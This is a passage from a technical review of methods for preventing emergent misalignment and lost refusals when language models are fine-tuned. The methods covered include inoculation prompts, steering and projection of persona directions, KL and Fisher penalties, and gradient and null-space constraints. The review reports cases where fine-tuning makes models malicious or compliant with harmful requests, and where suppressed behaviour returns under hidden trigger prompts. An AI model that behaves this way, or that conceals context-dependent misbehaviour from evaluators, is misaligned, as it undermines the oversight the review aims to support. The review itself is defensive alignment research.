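Inoculation had a weaker effect. It cut broad misalignment by an average of 42% in the smaller model, while preserving most of the narrow behaviour. In the larger model it cut broad misalignment by 80%, but the model also lost between 31% and 53% of its narrow behaviour on the advice datasets. This may be because the larger model plays the evil assistant more convincingly, so the prompt accounts for more of the harmful replies.

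Steering also made the smaller model more coherent. On general questions, 4.1% of its answers were incoherent, compared with 18.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 14.0% after inoculation. These are averages over the four datasets, with one training run on each.

The wording of the inoculation prompt may matter a lot. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA on insecure code, presented as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. This framing reduced the model's rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 4.75% to zero (0 of 800), and two further training runs gave the same result. The share of its coherent code that was insecure fell from 27.8% to 9.7%, so most of the narrow behaviour disappeared as well.

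### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

Neither method stopped the smaller model from learning harmless tasks in supervised fine-tuning. On arithmetic with swapped signs, both methods scored between 31.8% and 39.2% on the three altered tiers, much like ordinary fine-tuning. On the questions in Faroese, the steered model scored 48.8% and the inoculated one 43.0%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues repeated the Faroese experiment several times and found that both methods consistently improved the score.

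A developer who only wants to teach harmless skills might therefore accept the loss of harmful narrow behaviour under steering.

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Ordinary training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems from 66.33% to 90.66%. With weak steering, at $\alpha = 1$, accuracy was 66.00%, about the same as before training. With strong steering, at $\alpha = 5$, it fell to 38.33%. These figures are averages over three runs, and the runs with steering varied by about 10 points.

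The likely reason is that the model has to write its own answers in reinforcement learning, whereas the dataset supplies good ones in supervised fine-tuning. A model impaired by the steering vector may rarely produce a correct answer, which leaves little to reward. Kaczér and colleagues saw the reward collapse during the steered runs.

Inoculation caused no such collapse, and accuracy reached 91.00%. The experiment measured only mathematical ability, so it doesn't show whether inoculation prevents misalignment during reinforcement learning.

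### Persona drift after inoculation

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested inoculation on harmless data by adding requests for bad behaviour, such as logical fallacies, to about half of the training prompts. After long training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct drifted about as far towards Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Unlike the KL penalty and ORPO, inoculation therefore did not protect against this drift.

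Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that inoculation helps only when a test prompt resembles the training prompts. The personality questions contained no request for bad behaviour, so they may not have triggered anything the model learned from the inoculated prompts.

The experiment may also have been a poor fit for the method. An inoculation prompt is meant to account for a bad trait in the training replies, but these replies were ordinary maths solutions. Pairing a request for a fallacy with a correct solution may instead teach the model to ignore such requests. The result is good evidence that inoculation doesn't prevent the drift that follows harmless training, but weaker evidence about its effect on harmful data.

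The researchers also report that inoculation made models more resistant to jailbreaks, but their averages support this only weakly. On the maths data, jailbreaks succeeded 10.1% of the time after inoculation and 8.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the legal and cybersecurity data, jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often after inoculation, but the differences were within the margin of error.

### The return of suppressed behaviour

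A model trained with an inoculation prompt can learn to misbehave only when that prompt is present. The usual tests don't include the prompt, so they may miss the misbehaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model gave misaligned answers under the same prompt, possibly because it was just following the prompt. It also gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including one that described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code behaved well under those harmless prompts.

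The researchers also retested the educational control from the original insecure-code experiment, in which the user openly asks for vulnerable code. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they wrapped the questions in text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, while the model trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4.1 had therefore learned some malice that appeared mainly in the right context, although the control had seemed to show that a model could learn to write vulnerable code without becoming malicious. In GPT-4o the effect was almost absent, at 0.3%.

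A prompt that means the opposite of the training instruction can still trigger the bad trait. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which 90 answers matched facts from Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the format of those 90 examples. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time. The rate was close to 100% when the training instruction was restored, and it was also substantial when the prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

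This result also depended on the inoculation prompt. When the training prompt asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the Hitler persona returned only under prompts very similar to that one.

*Inoculation Adapters* (June 2026) found the same kind of leakage in other models, with the bad trait returning under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Replacing the prompt with a trained adapter led to far fewer of these unexpected triggers. The paper also describes an argument by Riché and Warncke that a fixed training prompt can tie any trait to that prompt, including traits it doesn't mention. Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation would then come from testing the model in a different context. This might also explain why Kaczér and colleagues saw harmful narrow behaviour decline in the larger model, since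 they tested it without the training prompt.

The triggers are somewhat predictable. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Activation similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than text similarity did. A developer could use this measure to choose which prompts to test, but it would not remove the behaviour.

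Training a model on its own replies may reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia but truthful, helpful answers to everything else. Under that prompt, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned when Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The model can't have been merely following instructions, because the prompt asked for truthful, helpful answers to these questions. Using the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

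### Projecting the trait out

Projection removes part of the activations throughout training instead of adding to them. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a subspace found before any harmful fine-tuning.

To find the subspace, Nadaf had the model write answers under a neutral prompt. The model then read each answer twice, once under a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once under one that described the writer as cautious. The text was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept up to four main directions in each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

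If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - QQ^{\top}h.$$

The projection removes at most four of the layer's 5,120 dimensions at every token of every training example. It also removes the components in these directions from the gradients that flow back through the layer. It has no coefficient to tune, and Nadaf switched it off before testing the model.

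After ordinary fine-tuning on reckless advice, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. With the projection, the rate was 0.0% across 2,100 answers from three training runs. The average coherence score also rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so garbled answers don't explain the drop in misalignment. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size instead gave a misalignment rate of 27.5%.

The random subspace is a weak control because it probably contains much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace does. Nadaf acknowledges having no control matched for this. To check whether the projection simply damaged the model's usual assistant character, which overlaps with the persona subspace, Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the training. Misalignment was still 0.0%.

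The timing also mattered. When Nadaf applied the projection only after training, to a model that was already misaligned, it removed 36% of the misalignment. The subspace therefore seems more important for forming the misaligned behaviour than for expressing it later.

Nadaf also reports that misalignment did not return in a second epoch, by which point BLOCK-EM's penalty was already failing. Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait direction, but according to Nadaf, their model learned to represent the trait along other directions. The test covered only two epochs on one model, but the projection has so far worked better than these penalties.

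### The loss of narrow behaviour under projection

The projected model also stopped giving the reckless advice it was trained to give. Nadaf's score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although the planned limit was a drop of 0.05.

Nadaf warns against treating this fall as a separate finding. The narrow score comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, but uses a different threshold and subset of questions. If a judge rates most of the ordinary model's answers at 20 out of 100 and nearly all of the projected model's answers above 90, both the misalignment rate and the narrow score will fall to zero, because both count low ratings.

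The fall still means that the judge no longer found reckless advice in the training domain. But it can't show whether the projection removed a general tendency towards malice, which included the reckless advice, or the model's ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these.

Under the same projection, a model trained on harmless data still scored perfectly on its task. Nadaf doesn't count this as independent evidence either, since the score again depends on the alignment ratings. A harmless task scored by counting correct answers, such as arithmetic with swapped signs, would be more informative.

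### Concept ablation and persona-orthogonal fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same operation but finds the directions differently. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method finds them with sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis (which identifies the main patterns of variation in the activations), projects them out during fine-tuning, and switches the projection off for testing. Projecting out directions from principal component analysis reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral Small. Nadaf notes that the directions come from comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one, so the developer must first produce a misaligned model.

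In persona-orthogonal fine-tuning, Drake and Eberstadt project out a single "persona" direction, the difference between the average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. After they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA and this method, 2.0% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. Across three training runs, the rates were 0.8 to 2.0% when they projected out the persona direction and 5.1 to 10.0% for random ones.

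This model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the control, so it kept most of the narrow behaviour that the control showed. However, the ordinarily trained model in the inoculation experiment did so 27.8% of the time. If the two experiments measured insecure code in the same way, projecting out even a random direction removed much of this behaviour.

### Steering away from the trait

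Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from malice during training made it more misaligned. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% without steering to 49.7% with it, averaged over three runs. Steering with random vectors of the same length gave 15.5 to 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

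In one run, the researchers also tried steering at half strength, which raised misalignment from 24.0% to 37.8%. At full strength, it rose to 51.2%. Misalignment rose less in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 19.2% to 28.4%, while random vectors gave an average of 12.0%.

Drake and Eberstadt propose that training compensates for the subtraction. The bad advice is easier to predict with some malice in the activations, so when the researchers take malice away, the weights learn to supply more of it. The one-dimensional example shows the same thing. The weights still settle at $w = 1 - s$, but $s$ is now negative:

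| During training | Malice supplied by the weights | Malice after the intervention ends |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 |
| Add one unit | 0 | 0 |
| Add two units | −1 | −1 |
| Subtract one unit | 2 | 2 |
| Project the direction out | 0 | 0 |

Projection sets the malice to zero whatever the value of $w$, so increasing $w$ doesn't lower the loss and training has no tendency to increase it. With subtraction, increasing $w$ still lowers the loss, and $w$ has to grow more to offset the amount subtracted. The example leaves out all other directions, and a real model could still become misaligned along those under projection.

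Drake and Eberstadt added the persona direction while training the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, to see whether this would make it misaligned. Only 0.50% of its answers were misaligned afterwards, the same as without steering. This also fits the explanation that training does little to build a trait into the weights when the vector already supplies it.

### Does the data or the operation explain the difference?

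Drake and Eberstadt think the kind of training data also matters. In their account, insecure code doesn't look openly malicious, and the persona is a convenient shortcut for learning it. If projection blocks the shortcut, the model can learn the code another way. With openly harmful medical advice, malice is part of what the model is learning, so the model compensates when pushed away from it. They therefore warn that removing the direction can backfire on such data.

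Their main experiments don't separate the two explanations, because projection succeeded on insecure code and subtraction failed on medical advice. The fine-tuning method also differed. Nadaf successfully used projection on openly harmful advice, which suggests that the operation matters more than the data, but Nadaf removed several directions instead of one and trained with LoRA instead of updating all the weights. Nadaf also reports that Drake and Eberstadt applied projection at two other model sizes with a different fine-tuning method, and that misalignment fell both times. A cleaner test would compare projection with subtraction using the same model, data and fine-tuning method.

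Projection also seems to backfire in one case. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues studied an evil vector and a related vector that separates socially good from bad traits. Removing either direction raised misalignment above 40%, while strengthening it brought misalignment below 3%. Removing a direction doesn't push the model past zero, as subtraction can, so overshooting can't explain this result. The researchers think these directions act as guardrails, and a model may well need some representation of evil to avoid it. At least some of their tests used models that had already been fine-tuned, so the result doesn't directly contradict Nadaf's, where projection worked best during training. Still, it means developers can't assume that deleting a direction labelled "evil" will make a model safer.

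## Can misalignment be blocked in the weights or gradients?

A developer could restrict how the weights change instead of projecting a trait out of the activations in every forward pass of training. The simplest restriction needs no probe questions or second model during training, but the developer must work out in advance which weight changes cause harm.

### From the KL penalty to the Fisher matrix

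A KL penalty on alignment data leads to a natural choice of weight penalty. Write $\Delta\theta$ for the change in the weights. The penalty is the average over the alignment prompts of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}}\big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(y \mid x)\big].$$

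For a small change, one can expand the last logarithm in powers of $\Delta\theta$. The first-order term averages to zero, because the probabilities of all replies must still add up to one. The second-order term contains the average second derivative of the log probability. By the same fact about probabilities, this equals minus the average product of first derivatives. The result is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}}\big[\nabla \log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

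$F$ is the Fisher information matrix on the alignment data. It measures how strongly each weight change affects the model's replies to the prompts in that data. Suppose $F$ is diagonal, with an entry of 4 for one weight and 0.01 for another. Moving the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the penalty, and moving the second by 2 adds the same amount.

A plain penalty on weight drift, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$, replaces $F$ with the identity matrix and so treats all weights alike. The full matrix is far too large to store, since a model with 7 billion weights would need about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method for preventing forgetting, keeps only the diagonal:

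$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

This is more selective than plain drift, because weights that hardly affect the alignment data can move freely to learn the task.

### Where the approximation fails

The diagonal of the Fisher matrix ignores interactions between weights. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends on the sum of two weights, so that every entry of the $2 \times 2$ Fisher matrix is 1. Under the full matrix, the penalty is 2 for raising both weights by one unit and 0 for raising one while lowering the other by the same amount. Elastic weight consolidation gives both changes a penalty of 1, which is too low for the harmful first change and too high for the harmless second one.

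The quadratic formula can also greatly underestimate the divergence when the model starts out very sure of its answer. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.999, and training moves the underlying score until the probability is 0.5. The true divergence is about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives only 0.024, because the Fisher entry for the score is $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is close to one. A model with very firm refusals may therefore get little protection from this penalty.

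Even the full matrix has the same limits as the KL penalty it approximates. That penalty covers only the alignment data and discourages good changes as well as bad ones.

### Elastic weight consolidation in practice

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared elastic weight consolidation with several other methods for preserving refusals. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that look dangerous. They then fine-tuned it with rank-8 LoRA on school maths, film reviews or Python code. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled, followed by its score on the task.

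| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Penalty on final activations | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Replay of stored outputs | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

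On maths, elastic weight consolidation barely restrained the model and left two-thirds of the harm. On Python, it prevented most of the harm but also more than half of the learning. Each task has only one result, so a different $\lambda$ might have given a better balance.

The replay method also protects behaviour on safety data. It stores 250 to 500 safety prompts with the original model's raw output scores, and penalises the squared change in those scores. This is close to a KL penalty on alignment data, and it worked far better than the weight penalty. Much of the protection therefore seems to be lost when the outputs are approximated with a fixed diagonal matrix instead of measured directly. However, in a later test with some harmful training data, the maths model trained with replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

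*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) describes a more selective Fisher penalty. It splits the LoRA update into an alignment-critical part $\Delta W_A$ and a task part $\Delta W_T$, and adds

$$\lambda_A\,\lVert F^{1/2}\,\Delta W_A\rVert^2 + \lambda_T\,\lVert H^{1/2}\,\Delta W_T\rVert^2$$

to the loss. The optional matrix $H$ stabilises learning on the task. The Fisher matrix then no longer restrains the task part directly, but the method depends on making the split correctly.

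### Gradient projection

Gradient projection edits each training step instead of adding a penalty. At every step, the program computes the task gradient $g$ and the gradient $g_A$ of the loss on some alignment examples. Training moves the weights along $-g$, so to first order the alignment loss rises if $g \cdot g_A$ is negative. In that case, the version that Alssum and colleagues tested replaces the task gradient with

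$$g - \frac{g \cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\,g_A.$$

If the task gradient is $g = (3, -1)$ and the alignment gradient is $g_A = (0, 1)$, their dot product is −1 and the method changes the task gradient to $(3, 0)$. The step keeps the part of the task gradient that doesn't conflict with alignment, and it no longer raises the alignment loss. The method is one-sided because it leaves the gradient unchanged when the dot product is positive, which means the step already helps alignment.

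On harmless data it was the best all-round method in the table, and it was among the best in the sycophancy experiment by Azarbal and colleagues. It did worse when a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful requests with compliant answers. The model then fulfilled 16.6% of harmful requests after maths training, 15.0% after film reviews and 6.8% after Python. With replay of stored outputs, the rates were 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7%.

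Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between harmful examples and refusals. The projection removes only one direction, the average gradient over a few stored examples, and harmful data can push the model in many others. The guarantee also holds only for very small steps. The original model already does well on the safety data, so $g_A$ starts small and noisy and gives a clear direction only after some damage has occurred.

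The penalty on final activations failed more abruptly. It held the harm rate to 2.7% when a tenth of the maths data was harmful, but the rate jumped to 55.6% when a fifth was harmful. Replay still held the rate to 3.5% at that higher proportion.

### Null-space projection

A stricter approach preserves everything a layer computes on a chosen set of prompts. Let the columns of $K$ be the activations that enter a weight matrix $W$ when the model processes those prompts. If the update satisfies $\Delta W K = 0$, the layer's output on those prompts does not change.

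*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) explains how to enforce this with little compute. $K$ has one column for every token, possibly millions, but $KK^{\top}$ is only as wide as the layer and has the same null space. A singular value decomposition of $KK^{\top}$ gives the directions that the protected activations don't use. If the columns of $U_0$ are those directions, multiplying each update by $U_0U_0^{\top}$ confines it to them.

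That paper uses the method in reverse, to protect a model's general abilities during safety training. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) applies the same idea to fine-tuning. Its method, GuardSpace, starts the adapter in directions that matter little for safety and then projects its updates so that activations on harmful prompts stay unchanged.

An exact null space may not exist, because the activations from enough varied prompts will use every direction. A developer then has to treat the least-used directions as free to change, which makes the protection approximate. Harmful requests unlike the protected ones may also produce activations outside the protected space. This gap is serious for emergent misalignment, because the model can give a malicious answer to an ordinary question about boredom.

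### Safe LoRA and the direction of alignment training

Many developers release both a base model and a chat version trained to be helpful and safe. The difference between their weights, $V = W_{\mathrm{aligned}} - W_{\mathrm{base}}$, is what that training changed, and a developer can compute it without any alignment data. Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) uses this difference to define a safe subspace and projects the LoRA update onto it after fine-tuning.

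Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, argue that projecting afterwards can disrupt what the layers have learned together. They apply a penalty during training instead:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I - C)\,\Delta W\rVert^2, \qquad C = v\,(v^{\top}v)^{-1}v^{\top}$$

Here $v$ is the alignment direction, so the method penalises every change to the model except movement along $v$. In the main test, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, followed by the task score.

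| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 48.0 / 94.5 | 11.2 / 89.2 | 6.0 / 93.3 |
| News topics | 17.6 / 84.3 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 |
| School maths | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 |
| General instructions | 20.4 / 49.8 | 5.2 / 54.7 | 3.2 / 58.9 |

Safe LoRA was less reliable in other experiments. When Alssum and colleagues trained on film reviews mixed with 10% harmful data, Safe LoRA lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 78.3% to 72.4%. It also did poorly in both experiments by Azarbal and colleagues.

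AsFT's results are good, but they don't show that the alignment direction matters. If $v$ is a single direction in a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the penalty leaves one dimension free out of 16.8 million. It is then almost the same as a plain penalty on weight drift, which the comparison doesn't include. (Treating the difference as a whole matrix wouldn't help, because a matrix of full rank spans every direction and would leave nothing to penalise.)

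As evidence for the alignment direction, Yang and colleagues report that updates from harmful data were almost perpendicular to it, with an average cosine of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random updates. But this doesn't show that most perpendicular updates are harmful. They also found that penalising only movement along the alignment direction did not reduce harm, but this is as weak a control as penalising a random direction.

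A variant of AsFT for developers without the base model uses harmful data to estimate the harmful directions and steers training away from them. Across five sizes of the news dataset, the variant lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0%, while standard AsFT lowered it to 3.2%. Task accuracy was about the same. The weaker protection from the more narrowly targeted variant suggests that much of AsFT's benefit comes from restraining nearly all changes to the model.

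*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) questions these methods' premise that safety has its own directions in weight space. It takes the weight difference between an aligned model and its base model, and compares updates inside the main directions of that difference with updates outside them. It repeats the comparison with a model trained only to be harmless, to separate safety from everything else that chat training teaches. If safety and useful skills share the same directions, no projection can remove the harm without also removing some of the learning.

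### The curvature argument

A typical fine-tuning task has little to do with safety, so its gradient might be nearly perpendicular to the few directions that matter for refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this gives false reassurance, because training follows a curve. They describe training as a continuous flow in which the weights move at velocity $-g(\theta)$. After a short time $t$, the change in the weights is

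$$\Delta\theta = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3),$$

with $g$ and its derivative $\nabla g$ taken at the original model. The first term is the initial direction and the second is the acceleration, which comes from the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

The argument needs three conditions, which together they call the alignment instability condition:

- The Fisher matrix on the alignment data has a few large eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors span a small sensitive subspace, and the rest are close to zero.
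- The first gradient has almost no component in that subspace.
- The acceleration has a component there of at least $\gamma$, after weighting by the square root of the Fisher matrix.

Without the first-order term, movement into the sensitive subspace grows as $\gamma t^2/2$. The alignment loss is half the square of that distance, or $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, which could make a smooth decline look like a sudden collapse. The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and that the original model is already optimal on the alignment data, although an appendix relaxes the second assumption.

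The quadratic drift follows from these conditions, but the quartic loss does not. The proof subtracts an error term of order $t^3$ from the $t^4$ term, and for small $t$ the error is larger. Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, its refusal score changes by $u - v^2/2$, and its fine-tuning loss is $-v - uv$. When both weights start at zero, only $u$ affects refusals to first order and the first gradient points along $v$, so all three conditions hold. Training then gives $v \approx t$ and $u \approx t^2/2$. The weights drift into the sensitive direction, but the effects of $u$ and $v$ on the refusal score nearly cancel, so the alignment loss grows only like $t^8$. The quartic law therefore needs a further assumption that rules out such cancellation.

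Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small models and found that the Fisher matrix did have a few dominant eigenvalues. They also computed an overlap score, a compressed form of $\Delta W^{\top}F\,\Delta W$, for models trained on seven datasets. After full fine-tuning, the score was high for bad medical and financial advice and for openly harmful data, and mostly low for benign data. However, it was not high for a set of 100 harmless-looking examples that other researchers had selected because fine-tuning on them breaks safety. After LoRA fine-tuning, the score had no clear relation to harm.

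The paper does not measure the acceleration, because that would take too much computation, so its central mechanism remains untested. Its claim that degradation is inevitable also goes beyond its data. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school maths.

### Does curvature defeat a penalty?

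Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections protect a model only temporarily unless the developer keeps updating them. However, their theorem applies to training with no defence. If the developer removes the same sensitive directions from every training step, the weights never move along those directions, whatever the curvature.

A fixed projection can still fail because the sensitive directions change. In the two-weight model, a projection that holds $u$ at zero leaves $v$ free to grow, and the refusal score falls by $t^2/2$. At $t = 0.5$ the fall is 0.125, compared with about 0.008 when nothing holds $u$ in place. The projection makes the fall larger because $v$ has become sensitive in the meantime. The warning about fixed constraints is therefore reasonable, though the theorem doesn't establish it. An exact version of GuardSpace, which Springer and colleagues cite as a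 method of this type, would avoid the problem on its protected prompts, because the activations on those prompts would never change and so couldn't become sensitive to anything.

The argument is much weaker against a penalty that acts throughout training. Suppose that without a penalty, a sensitive weight $u$ would move with velocity $t$ at time $t$, reaching $t^2/2$. A penalty of $5u^2$ adds a pull of $-10u$, which strengthens as soon as $u$ moves away from zero. The weight still drifts, but far more slowly, reaching about 0.29 by $t = 3$ instead of 4.5.

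Elastic weight consolidation pulls back in this way, but its Fisher matrix comes from the original model and can go out of date. A KL penalty on alignment data measures the current outputs at every step, and the gradient projection that Alssum and colleagues tested recomputes $g_A$, so both can respond when new directions become sensitive. This is consistent with both methods ranking above elastic weight consolidation, though the experiments didn't isolate this cause.

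### Disrupted safety routing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* offers a different explanation for why refusals are fragile, in which the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. Full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fulfilled from 6.2% to 75.4%. For a version with 10,000 extra refusals in its training, the share rose from zero to 59.6%.

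To test whether examples that conflict with safety cause the damage, the researchers ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data, then trained on the 100 with the least conflict. The three versions of Llama still fulfilled 53 to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63 to 83% after training on random examples. Filtering out conflicting gradients at the start therefore helps, but not nearly enough. This is consistent with the idea that the first gradient predicts the damage poorly, but it doesn't show that curvature is the reason.

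They also tracked the largest Fisher eigenvalue in each layer, using refusals as the target replies. Safety training lowered it by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. After the 100 Alpaca examples, it rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer, while the corresponding eigenvalue for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

This is a problem for a Fisher penalty, because the matrix is smallest when the developer would estimate it. But the later rise may partly result from the damage, since refusals produce larger gradients as they become less likely, which raises this Fisher estimate. That doesn't explain why the estimate kept falling in the middle layers, so where the estimate changes may still be informative.

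The experiment that replaces activations is weaker evidence of where the damage is. Copying the safe model's final-layer activation into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But only a normalisation and the conversion to output scores come after that layer, so almost any cause of the damage would give this result.

Better evidence comes from how easily refusals return, which indicates that the model could still refuse. After the 100-example fine-tune, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. In the version with 10,000 extra refusals, starting the reply with a fixed apology cut the rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training.

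LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, also delayed the damage. With it, the original Llama fulfilled 2.4% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. The rates were much higher with ASAM, an optimiser that looks for weights where small perturbations barely change the loss, at 63.3% and 68.5%. Neither method targets safety. The researchers conclude that a lasting defence should protect the late layers directly, but they did not test a penalty that does so.

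### Weight constraints and emergent misalignment

Most of these experiments measure lost refusals. Nadaf tested weight constraints on emergent misalignment, using the persona subspace whose removal from the activations had prevented misalignment completely. The new experiment trained LoRA adapters only on the matrices that write into the residual stream, and removed the subspace from the gradient of the adapter's $B$ matrix:

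$$\nabla B \leftarrow (I - UU^{\top})\,\nabla B$$

The columns of $U$ span the subspace, which has at most 12 dimensions. The projection had almost no effect. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time with the projection and 26.7% without it, and its score for the narrow behaviour was 0.819 with the projection and 0.801 without it.

A likely reason is that the filter only stops the adapters from writing into the subspace directly. They can still write in another direction, which later layers can convert into the persona. A projection on the activations removes the persona however it arose. The comparison isn't exact, since the experiment on activations also trained more of the model's matrices.

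Keeping only the part of the gradient inside the subspace lowered misalignment to 11.5%, but it also lowered the narrow score to 0.507. The persona subspace is therefore not the main route by which fine-tuning makes the model malicious, and it is not separate from the task either.

Nadaf then looked for directions in the weights. Three published models had become misaligned after training on medical, financial or sports advice, and their weight changes shared eight main directions. Output probabilities on general text were about seven times as sensitive to changes along these directions as to changes along random directions. A Fisher penalty would therefore be larger for changes along the shared directions, though Nadaf did not try one.

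Nadaf instead barred fine-tuning from writing into the core at all. The main measure, the log probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones, fell by 0.541 nats, compared with 0.149 for a random core. The evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.033 when test items are counted separately and 0.052 when related items are grouped. The judged rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

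The constraint also weakened the model's ability to portray a capable villain on request. A second margin, which measures this ability, fell from 9.31 to 3.50, compared with 9.56 under the random constraint. This loss could matter to a novelist, or to a developer who needs a model to recognise or imitate an attacker.

Editing the weights after training did not work either. The persona component made up only 0.3% of a misaligned model's total weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf also projected the persona subspace out of the weights that write into the residual stream, then steered the edited model towards the persona. Misalignment reappeared at the same steering strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to remove.

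## How far can the comparisons between methods be trusted?

None of the studies described so far tests all the methods under the same conditions, and the two broadest comparisons favour different ones. Kaczér and colleagues rank their selected general examples first. Ustaomeroglu and Qu rank BLOCK-EM first, but they did not compare it with adding good examples to the training data. Both rankings could therefore be right, and neither shows which of the two top-ranked methods is better. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no matched comparison between the Safety-Direction Penalty and outside defences.

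### Conflicting rankings

Even within one study, the ranking of methods depends on what the researchers count as success. The next table shows Kaczér and colleagues' results relative to ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over their four harmful datasets.

| Method | Broad misalignment removed, 7B | Broad misalignment removed, 32B | Narrow behaviour kept, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive steering | 97% | 98% | 24% |
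| KL penalty | 91% | 93% | 37% |
| Selected examples, 5% | 94% | 87% | 91% |

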